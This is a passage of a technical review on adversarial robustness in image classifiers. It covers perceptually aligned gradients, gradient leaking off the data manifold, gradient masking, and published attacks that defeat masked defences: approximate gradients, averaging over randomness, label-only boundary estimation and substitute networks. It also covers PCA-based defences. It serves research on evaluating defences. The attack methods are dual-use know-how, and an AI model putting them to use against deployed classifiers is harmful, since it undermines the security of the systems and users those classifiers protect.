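Tsipras and colleagues also followed the gradients much further than an attacker normally would. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network against l2 perturbations of length 0.314, then allowed perturbations of length up to 4.7. The altered images often looked like members of another class, while images altered using an ordinary network's gradients only became noisier. They describe these experiments as exploratory.

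*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. The effect, which the paper calls *perceptually aligned gradients*, is therefore not unique to adversarial training. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already reported more interpretable gradients in networks trained with a penalty on the gradient's length.

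Such pictures can mislead if they show the gradient of a single class's score. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every class's score changes the gradients of the scores but not the loss. For example, we could multiply each pixel value by the matching value in a drawing of a cat, sum the results, and add 1,000 times this sum to every score. Each score's gradient would then look like the drawing, but the network would classify every image as before. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss, which this trick can't change.

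### How closely do they follow the manifold?

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, measured how far adversarial images lie from the data manifold. They reconstructed each image with a generative model and measured the distance between the two. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial images made for adversarially trained networks were closer to the manifold than those made for ordinary networks. Training against larger perturbations brought them closer still. They compared these distances with those of unaltered test images, not randomly perturbed ones, so the result doesn't show how the gradients compare with random directions.

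Bordt and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the tangent space on their generated digits. The average cosine was 0.68 for an adversarially trained network and 0.31 for the ordinary one, or angles of about 47 and 72 degrees. By the cosine relation, this increase would make the nearest error about 2.2 times as far away if the distance along the manifold stayed the same. Even so, the robust gradient's normal part is slightly longer than its tangent part.

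Adversarial training also improved the alignment on Bordt and colleagues' other datasets. Li and colleagues measured adversarially trained ImageNet networks and found more of the gradient in the main directions of the data. But Bordt and colleagues used the gradient of a single class's score, so a function shared by all the scores could have affected their figures.

In their user study, volunteers compared the tangent and normal parts of gradients for digits. They chose the tangent part as more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the normal part. But even a random vector in the tangent space looks structured, so a structured picture of a gradient doesn't show that the network uses the features the picture shows.

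Salvatore and colleagues found much weaker alignment when they looked at whole regions of pixel space instead of gradients. They compared the main directions of natural images with the main directions of the region that a network confidently assigns to a class. These directions matched at chance level for ordinary networks and only slightly above chance for the most robust ones.

### Gradients on an uninformative block

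Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradient entries are the most useful for classification. They trained new networks on images that kept only a certain percentage of their pixels, either those with the largest entries or those with the smallest. When the gradients came from ordinary ResNets and less than 40% of the pixels were kept, the pixels with the smallest entries gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. With gradients from adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest entries generally gave higher accuracy.

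In real photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels a network needs. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, in which each image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other always contains a square with diagonal lines, which is unrelated to the class.

Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of new images correctly, and blanking the uninformative block almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of networks trained against l2 perturbations highlighted only the digit.

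Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinary networks' gradients highlight a block because the digit appears there in other images. To check, they made a version in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit. They call the original effect *feature leakage*, meaning that the gradient at one image highlights places where informative features appear in other images.

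### Why feature leakage is not gradient leaking

Feature leakage concerns which parts of an image the gradient highlights, while gradient leaking concerns the angle between the gradient and the data manifold. A simplified dataset from the paper shows the difference. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. Shah and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient is equally large on the first five numbers and zero on the last five. Ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units showed the same gradient pattern.

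Four fifths of this gradient's squared length comes from coordinates that are zero in the given input, which is severe feature leakage. But across the whole dataset, the inputs vary in exactly the first five directions, so the PCA proportion α₅ is 1, which indicates no gradient leaking. Conversely, a random weight on a pixel that is black in every image produces gradient leaking without feature leakage, because the pixel never contains a feature.

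The two can coincide if we use the tangent space at a single input. Suppose the non-zero number can vary slightly in size. Then the only tangent direction at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), with the last five zeros omitted, is the first coordinate. The gradient (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with that direction. If the classifier adds the five numbers, its boundary is 1 away along the first coordinate but 0.45 away along the gradient.

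This example also suggests why adversarial training removes feature leakage. An attacker can reverse the sign of the sum by shifting each of the five numbers by slightly more than 0.2. Shah and colleagues trained a network against shifts of up to 0.35, which a classifier that adds the numbers can't withstand. The trained network's gradient was concentrated on the non-zero number in each input.

### Robustness off the manifold

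Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute aligned gradients to *off-manifold robustness* in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* A network has this property if its output changes little when noise moves an image off the manifold. They prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to having a gradient close to the tangent space.

The reason is that a small noise vector u changes the output by ∇f · u. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². Keeping only the normal part of the noise gives σ²‖v⊥‖². The ratio of the second to the first is ‖v⊥‖²/‖∇f‖², the normal part's share of the gradient's squared length. Off-manifold robustness therefore means the same thing as a small leak, which leaves open why robust training produces it.

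Srinivas and colleagues suggest an answer for networks trained with a penalty on ‖∇f‖². By Pythagoras, the penalty is the sum of a tangent term and a normal term. A network needs some tangent slope to tell the classes apart, so reducing it raises the classification loss. Removing the normal slope does not raise that loss if the data lie exactly on the manifold. In the earlier two-pixel example, the penalty would reduce the weight of 28.6 on the second pixel to zero without changing any data point's score.

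Removing the normal slope lowers accuracy if the slope reflects small-scale features that help predict the label. Kim and colleagues, who think adversarial training undoes boundary tilting, found a trade-off of this kind on CIFAR-10, where networks with more interpretable gradients tended to be less accurate.

To see how the two kinds of robustness develop, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and increasing amounts of regularisation. They measured how much the output changed when they moved images along an estimated tangent space or perpendicular to it. They also compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate which small changes make an image more probable. They describe three regimes:

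| Regime | Sensitivity to noise | Accuracy | Resemblance to the diffusion model's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher off the manifold than on it | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower off the manifold than on it | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Falls on the manifold too | Falls steeply | Declines |

A more robust network therefore does not always have more meaningful gradients. If a network's output does not change along the data manifold, it does not reflect the differences between classes.

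The second regime may require less alignment than its description suggests. If the on- and off-manifold perturbations were equally long, as the paper's description implies, a gradient biased toward neither would respond equally to both. The first regime would then correspond to gradients that leak more than they would by chance, which agrees with two of the earlier measurements on CIFAR-10. With a 128-dimensional tangent space, a gradient would enter the second regime once just over 4% of its squared length was tangent to the data.

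"Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible. Srinivas and colleagues argue that its gradient follows only the informative part of an image, such as a bird but not the sky behind it. They tested this by adding an irrelevant letter A to MNIST images. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. But the most accurate classifier is not always robust. Tsipras and colleagues construct a dataset on which any classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

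### Does alignment cause robustness?

Robust training could align gradients with the data without that alignment contributing to robustness. To test this, researchers have trained networks directly to have aligned gradients, without using adversarial examples.

In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier together with a second network, which was trained to distinguish the classifier's gradients from real images. The classifier's gradients came to look like images, and its accuracy under attack improved on three datasets. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) also reported that training for interpretable gradients improved robustness.

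The result of Chan and colleagues did not hold under stronger attacks on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), reduced their network's accuracy from the reported 15.5% to 0.26%.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) provide stronger evidence in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* because they tested their networks with AutoAttack. For each training image and class, they chose a target direction and penalised the angle between that direction and the gradient of the class's score. Some targets pointed from the image towards the average image of the class, and others came from a diffusion model. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

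| Training | Unaltered images | l2 attack, length 0.5 | l-infinity attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned with class averages | 81% | 47% | 11% |
| Aligned with a diffusion model | 79% | 55% | 24% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 87% | 61% | 20% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 82% | 57% | 38% |

Increasing the weight of the penalty made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. Robustness also depended on the choice of target. With a vision transformer, another kind of image network, accuracy under the l2 attack was 61% with the diffusion targets but only 14% with class averages.

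These experiments show that training for alignment can make a network robust, but they don't isolate alignment as the cause. The class-average targets also favour a simple boundary. If the gradient of each class's score were exactly the class average minus the image, the difference between any two scores would have the same gradient everywhere, pointing from one average to the other, so the boundary between the two classes would be linear. Such a network would be the nearest-centroid classifier that Tanay and Griffin used as their untilted reference. The diffusion targets add information from a model trained on noisy images, which lie off the manifold.

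A more direct test of the causal claim would use a training objective that rewards only the tangent part of the gradient. Peng and colleagues used such an objective to study model inversion, the reconstruction of private training images, and found that networks with better-aligned gradients were more vulnerable to it. The test would measure the distance to the decision boundary in these networks.

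Newer work on privacy supports the correlation between robustness and alignment. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that more robust networks generally had more recognisable structure in the gradients used for inversion, and that these networks revealed more about their training data.

### Meaningful gradients in fragile networks

The cosine relation implies that alignment can't guarantee robustness. Even when the gradient is perfectly aligned and the cosine is 1, the boundary can be close along the manifold.

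*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found that adversarial training with very small perturbations produced meaningful gradients and accuracy similar to that of ordinary training, but not high robustness. ME-Net, a defence that reconstructs images from incomplete pixels, also had interpretable gradients, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 40.8% to 18.2%.

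*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes a more recent defence, which combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy, resized copies of the image. Following the defence's gradient from a plain grey image produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which the paper presents as a side effect of robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of the defence's apparent robustness came from gradient masking. They attacked an easier version that simply averages predictions instead of using the defence's unusual rule for combining them, then tested the resulting images on the original. They also averaged the gradient over many random copies of each image. With changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was 62% under AutoAttack but 11% under their attack on CIFAR-10,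 and 48% compared with 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that an error in the first version of their attack made some perturbations up to 20 times as large as the limit. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected attack. Fort maintains that the defence keeps some robustness and that properly limited attacks on it often make changes that people find meaningful. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of the perturbations look meaningful but say that others don't.

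Both sides can be right about the pictures, because turning a grey image into a recognisable one takes large steps, while robustness depends on what happens within 8/255 of a real image. A gradient can point towards a recognisable cat over long distances even if the decision boundary is a short step away.

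## Does hiding the gradient protect a classifier whose boundary is close to the data?

Hiding the gradient stops attacks that need it, but it doesn't move the decision boundary. If the boundary is close to the data, a small perturbation perpendicular to the boundary can still cause an error. An attacker can find that perturbation from predicted labels alone, or by using another network. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

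### Gradient masking

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, use the term "gradient masking" for defences that build a classifier without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Its answer stays the same over regions and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They warn that an attacker could discover the sensitive directions by other means. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that if a defence disrupts the search for adversarial examples but doesn't correct the network's wrong answers, examples found using another network can evade it.

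Defensive distillation, an early defence, masks gradients by making them so small that they round to zero. It trains one network to reproduce the output probabilities of another, and during training it divides all the class scores by a number T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. If T is 100 and the correct class leads by 5 after the division, the undivided scores differ by 500. After training, T goes back to 1, so the network gives the wrong class a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, and so does the gradient of the loss. But changing T doesn't change which class has the highest score, so it leaves the boundary where it was.

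*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reports that distillation at first cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The rate returned to almost 100% when attackers used the gradient of the raw scores instead.

Masking can also appear in networks that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two ordinary networks trained on voting data. The networks often output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and the paper attributes the zero gradients to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A modified loss overcame the problem.

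### How masking differs from leaking

Gradient leaking concerns the direction of the true gradient, and therefore where the boundary lies. Masking changes the gradient an attacker can measure at the image. The two-pixel example from the first section illustrates both, with one classifier that has the harmless score x₁ and another that has the leaky score x₁ + 28.6x₂. We can mask either classifier by replacing its score with 1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative.

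| Classifier | Gradient at (3, 0) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Leak | (1, 28.6) | 0.105 |
| No leak, masked | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Leak, masked | (0, 0) | 0.105 |

Rounding removes both gradients but changes neither distance. Once a classifier masks its gradient, the gradient no longer shows whether the classifier is robust.

Masking can also spoil a measurement of leaking. The PCA proportion depends on the gradient at the image, so a defence that distorts this gradient could raise the proportion without moving the boundary.

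Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far a defence moves the boundary. They compared an ordinary digit network with one that had an early form of adversarial training. Along adversarial directions, the ordinary network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the defended network's boundary was 0.63 from the ordinary one, compared with a gap of 0.32 between two undefended networks. The defence moved the boundary, but a perturbation of about 2.27 would typically cross both boundaries, and the attack used perturbations of length 5.

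### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues call a masked gradient "obfuscated" if the design of the defence necessarily causes the masking. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** don't exist or are wrong, usually because part of the defence isn't differentiable.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence randomly alters the image or the network.
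- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** become too small or too large to use. This can happen when a defence passes an image through a network many times before classifying it.

The table lists the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. The accuracies are for each defence alone, without added adversarial training.

| Defence | What it does | Gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
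| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from an image's distances to its neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off units | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | 0% |
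| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable images | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generator | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

The two remaining defences were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the reported robustness of either. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.031, and the other kept 15% against changes half as large.

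Thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually doesn't change these digits, so the gradient is zero. The attack gets around this by running the real defence forwards but replacing the encoding with a smooth ramp when it computes the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation. If a defence only cleans up an image slightly, the attack can treat the cleaning step as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient.

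Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training also had a reported accuracy of 80%. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so masking the gradient made adversarial training less effective here. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and couldn't withstand a stronger one.

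Against random defences, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. Random resizing was proposed with the claim that attacking a large number of random patterns was computationally impossible. Averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when an image counted as broken only if the classifier got it wrong all ten times it was tested.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are the defences most relevant to gradient leaking, because both try to return an image to the data manifold before classifying it. If they did this perfectly, a perturbation normal to the manifold would have no effect. On MNIST, however, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's own generator can produce. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged, so the classifier would still get them wrong. An attack on the complete system succeeded only 45%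 of the time because the actual projection is imperfect and alters these images.

### Masking that training produces

A network can also learn to mask its gradient. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on adversarial examples made in a single gradient step. Such training can succeed because the network becomes robust, or because it develops sharp curvature near each image, so that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction and the training attack produces only weak examples.

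They tested an Inception v3 network trained this way in earlier research. The table shows its error rate on ImageNet photographs when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step made for another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
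| Random step, then a single gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The network is still vulnerable, although it looks almost immune to the attack it trained against. A perturbation made for another network does more damage than one made from the network's own gradient, and a small random step away from the image removes most of the protection. The gradient has not vanished, since its average length is 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, but its direction has become less informative. The cosine between the single-step perturbation and one from a repeated attack fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

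The remedy in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* is to add adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks to the training data. The network in training can't weaken these by distorting its own gradient. With examples from two other networks, the highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%. Attacks with full access to the network that used a random step or repeated steps still succeeded about as often as before.

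### Finding the normal from labels alone

The shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so an attacker who knows the boundary normal knows which way to go. Two decision-based attacks estimate this normal without any gradient: HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, and GeoDA, from Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*. In outline, both work as follows:

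1. Start with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as the original with heavy noise added. Repeatedly halve the line between this image and the original to find a point on the boundary.
2. Add many small random vectors, or probes, to the boundary point, and ask the classifier for a label each time.
3. Keep a probe as it is if the label is wrong, and reverse it if the label is correct. Then average all the probes.
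4. Use the average as an estimate of the normal, find a closer point on the boundary, and repeat.

The averaging works because the signs line up in only one direction. On a flat boundary, a probe produces a wrong label exactly when it points towards the wrong side. After the reversals, every probe therefore has a positive component along the normal. If each coordinate of a probe has standard deviation σ, these components average σ√(2/π), or 0.80σ. The components along the boundary are as likely to be positive as negative, so they mostly cancel. After N probes in D dimensions, they leave a random remainder with a length of about σ√((D − 1)/N). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about

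1/√(1 + (π/2)(D − 1)/N)

| Probes | Cosine, 3,072 dimensions | Step needed, relative to the shortest | Cosine, 150,528 dimensions | Step needed, relative to the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 7.0 | 0.02 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.06 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 5.0 |

For a CIFAR-10 picture, 10,000 labels are enough to find a direction in which the boundary is only about 20% farther away than along the normal. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so collecting these labels would have taken less than six minutes.

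Real boundaries are curved, but they are nearly flat over the short distances that small probes cover. Chen and colleagues prove that, at a point on a smooth boundary, the expected estimate aligns with the normal as the probes shrink. Rahmati and colleagues prove that, with unlimited probes, their attack converges to the shortest perturbation if the boundary's radius of curvature is larger than its distance from the image.

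HopSkipJump's median perturbation for a CIFAR-10 DenseNet had a length of 0.48 after 1,000 queries, 0.18 after 5,000 and 0.12 after 20,000. The last figure is within the 0.1 to 0.3 that gradient-based attacks need on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

ImageNet photographs require more queries. GeoDA's median perturbation for a ResNet-50 was 11.76 long after 1,000 queries and 1.06 after 20,000. Drawing the probes only from smooth, low-frequency patterns reduced the length at 1,000 queries to 8.16. On a flat boundary, limiting the probes to a random subspace would not improve the estimate, because losing the part of the normal outside the subspace would cancel the gain from having fewer dimensions. The improvement therefore suggests that this network's normals align with smooth patterns more than chance would predict. This agrees with the ImageNet gradients that Li and colleagues measured, which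 also leaned towards the main directions of the data.

Chen and colleagues also tested HopSkipJump on defended MNIST networks, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.3. On a network with defensive distillation, the attack succeeded for 86% of the digits with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. On an adversarially trained network, it succeeded for only 11% with 50,000 queries. Adversarial training had moved the boundary farther from the digits, whereas distillation had left it nearby and only hidden the gradient.

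Label-only attacks need many queries close to the boundary, so a service could restrict such queries or answer "unknown" when its confidence is low. Randomised defences also make the boundary harder to locate. These measures make an attack take more effort, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

None of this depends on the gradient leaking hypothesis, because the probes locate the boundary without explaining why it is there. It could be close to the data because of small-scale features, overfitting, a gradient that is perpendicular to the data only by chance, or errors on the data manifold. In each case, the same small perturbation still crosses the boundary when the gradient is hidden.

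### Borrowing another network's gradient

An attacker can also train a substitute network and use its gradient. Papernot and colleagues queried the target for labels, trained a substitute on those labels, and made adversarial examples for the substitute. At every training temperature they tested, the distilled networks resisted a sign step computed from their own gradients but not one computed from the substitute's.

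They also used only predicted labels to attack digit classifiers they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services. After 800 queries, adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89% of the time.

Attacking a network through a substitute can also show whether a defence has moved the boundary. Papernot and colleagues trained one network against sign steps of 0.15 and another against steps of 0.3, then attacked both with steps of 0.3. The first network misclassified 10% of the examples made from its own gradient but 39% of those made from a substitute's. The second misclassified about 1% of both kinds. They concluded that training against very small perturbations masks the gradient, while training against larger ones can block the attack.

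Adversarial examples transfer because networks trained for the same task often share adversarial directions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues looked for perpendicular perturbations of length 5 that all pointed partly along the gradient. At most k perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient, so 25 directions can all have a cosine of 0.2. On average, 44 directions fooled a fully connected digit network, and 25 of these also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%.

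The overlap was smaller for two convolutional networks, where only about 2 of 15 directions transferred. Tramèr and colleagues also built a version of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier. A failed transfer attack therefore doesn't show that a defence is robust. For example, a substitute model would be little help against a leak from frozen random weights, but a label-only attack could still find the leak because it queries the target directly.

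### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking its gradient:

- **A single step works better than repeated steps.** Repeated steps should find stronger perturbations, so the repeated attack has probably become stuck.
- **An attack without access to the network works better than one with full access.** Extra information should not make an attack weaker.
- **An attack with no size limit fails on some images.** If the attacker can change an image completely, the classifier should have no accuracy left.
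- **Random sampling finds errors that a gradient-based attack misses.** The gradient should be a better guide than chance.
- **A larger size limit doesn't raise the success rate.** Every perturbation allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one.

They caution that the list may not cover every case. They also recommend an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the finished defence.

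Researchers still use these checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) varies attack strength and the limit on perturbation size, and compares attacks with and without access to the network. *Fluently Lying* (2026) treats stronger transfer attacks as the main sign of gradient masking and reports the opposite pattern for an object detector. However, it leaves label-only attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

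Giving an attack more steps or more random starting points is a common but weak check for gradient masking, since an attack that follows a useless gradient doesn't improve with more steps. *MemLoss* (2025) concludes that there was no masking from the fact that accuracy hardly fell under these checks. Its use of AutoAttack is better evidence, because that suite includes an attack that needs no gradient.

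*DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed gradient with the slope measured by moving an ImageNet picture a tiny distance in random directions. This can expose a wrong gradient, but it can miss the masking in the single-step Inception network, where the gradient was correct at the image but a poor guide to what happened farther away. The typical difference between slope and gradient was between 0.001 and 0.01, which is reassuring only if it is measured relative to the slope. The median gradient length was 1.67, which in 150,528 dimensions gives a slope of only about 0.004 in a typical random direction, so an absolute difference in that range could be as large as the slope itself.

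*Keep It Real* (2025) uses a more direct test on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. It replaces the gradient of one such defence with random noise and gets comparable results. The real gradient therefore guides the attack no better than noise does, and the paper attributes the defence's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

A label-only attack tests where the boundary is, but it needs enough queries. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that HopSkipJump succeeded 18.7% of the time against a malware detector, using 1,923 queries on average. Gradient-based attacks succeeded about as often or more often, which suggests that the detector wasn't just hiding its gradient, but the test would be more convincing with more queries.

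Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analyses have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. They collected 51 working implementations of published defences to test whether language models could break them automatically. The best agent they tested in early 2025 broke 21% of them. They also note that attacks that don't use gradients are often enough to break a defence, although attacks with full access to the network usually do better.

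## Does training against the leak make classifiers robust?

Training against the leak makes a network moderately more robust, but less so than adversarial training. Li and colleagues changed the training images so that a network would ignore the directions in which images vary least. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations that fooled a DenseNet became up to 3.4 times as long, compared with 7.4 times for a form of adversarial training. Another version of the defence seemed nearly as effective as adversarial training, but its accuracy under attack fell by a third when the attack took more steps.

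### Changing the training images

The defence works as follows:

1. Run PCA on the training images to rank directions by how much the images vary in them.
2. Keep each image's components in the first d directions and set the rest to zero.
3. In the next m directions, add random noise that is unrelated to the label. Its standard deviation is c times that of the original images in the same direction.
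4. Train a network on the modified images in the usual way, with the correct labels.
5. Test the network on ordinary, unmodified images.

Li and colleagues set both m and c to 10 and tried d = 800 and d = 300, calling the resulting networks noise800 and noise300. They left out the noise for pca800 and pca300.

The projection in step 2 removes small-scale features, so the network has to learn from larger ones. But the projection by itself does not constrain the network's slope in the directions it removes, because the training images no longer vary in those directions. Weight decay and smaller initial weights can reduce this slope, and the noise in step 3 does so more directly.

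In the two-pixel example from the first section, the harmless score x₁ and the leaky score x₁ + 28.6x₂ fit data on the horizontal axis equally well. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the second pixel, the harmless classifier still labels the point (3, 0) correctly every time, but the leaky one is right only 54% of the time. Training on data with this noise would push the weight of 28.6 towards zero.

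Adding noise in a few directions also affects the gradient in many others. With projection onto 800 directions, 18.3% of the DenseNet's gradient lay in the remaining 2,272. Adding noise in only ten of those reduced this share to 1.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that when a convolutional filter stops responding to one fine pattern, it also stops responding to similar ones.

The defence needs little compute, because PCA runs only once per dataset, while adversarial training attacks the images throughout training. Unlike Defense-GAN, it adds nothing to the finished network that would obviously mask the gradient.

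### Longer perturbations, lower accuracy

The table shows results for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues measured robustness with an attack that searches for the shortest l2 perturbation. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, penalises differences between a network's predictions for an image and for a perturbed copy. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Training | Error on ordinary images | α₃₀₀ | Mean perturbation length | Length / √α₃₀₀ |
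|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.92% | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| pca800 | 6.97% | 0.244 | 0.160 | 0.32 |
| noise800 | 8.82% | 0.460 | 0.208 | 0.31 |
| pca300 | 11.71% | 0.713 | 0.256 | 0.30 |
| noise300 | 16.53% | 0.942 | 0.308 | 0.32 |
| TRADES | 21.22% | 0.416 | 0.664 | 1.03 |

In the first five rows, the perturbations grow longer as the leak shrinks. Noise800's perturbations were 30% longer than pca800's, close to the 37% increase in √α₃₀₀, even though the noise made the average gradient longer (0.140 instead of 0.123). A longer gradient alone would have made noise800 more fragile, so this result supports Li and colleagues' view that the gradient's direction matters more than its length.

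The loss of accuracy suggests that the erased directions contained useful information. The first 300 directions hold nearly all of the images' variance, but erasing the rest nearly doubled the error. But some of the increase may come from testing on images with fine detail that the training images lacked.

The defence also worked on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of face photographs. In Li and colleagues' most robust version, the mean perturbation length rose from 0.623 to 1.410, but the error also rose, from 14.86% to 22.87%. The ordinary face network had 22.6% of its gradient in the first 1,200 directions, compared with 3.2% for a random direction. Reducing the leak can therefore help even when the gradient is closer to the data than a random direction would be.

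### Why is TRADES more robust despite a larger leak?

TRADES doesn't fit the pattern. More than half of its gradient lies outside the 300 main directions, compared with 6% for noise300, but its perturbations are 2.2 times as long as noise300's. If leaking alone determined robustness, noise300 should be the more robust network.

Li and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Their hypothesis doesn't address errors on the data manifold, and PCA only roughly approximates that manifold.

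We can examine the first reason with the cosine relation from the first section, which estimates the distance to the nearest error within the 300 main directions as the perturbation length divided by √α₃₀₀. This estimate varies little among the four modified networks (0.30 to 0.32) or among the Wide-ResNets (0.35 to 0.38). The defence therefore seems to turn the gradient towards the main directions without moving the errors in those directions farther away. The errors even seem slightly closer than in the ordinary networks.

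With TRADES, √α₃₀₀ is 3.2 times as large as in the ordinary DenseNet, and the estimated distance within the main directions is 2.3 times as large. Together, these factors account for perturbations 7.4 times as long. The split is approximate because the calculation uses averages and assumes a fairly flat boundary.

It also suggests a limit to the defence. The gradient of noise300 already lies almost entirely in the main directions, so removing the rest of the leak would lengthen its adversarial perturbations by only about 3%.

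As Li and colleagues object, adversarial training shortens the gradient's tangent part as well as its normal part. The part within the main directions, calculated by multiplying the average gradient length by √α₃₀₀, has a length of about 0.050 for the ordinary DenseNet, 0.058 for noise300 and 0.006 for TRADES. The part outside them has a length of about 0.243, 0.014 and 0.007, respectively. However, a gentler slope along the data isn't necessarily a defect, because it can mean that the prediction changes only after a larger, more meaningful change to the image.

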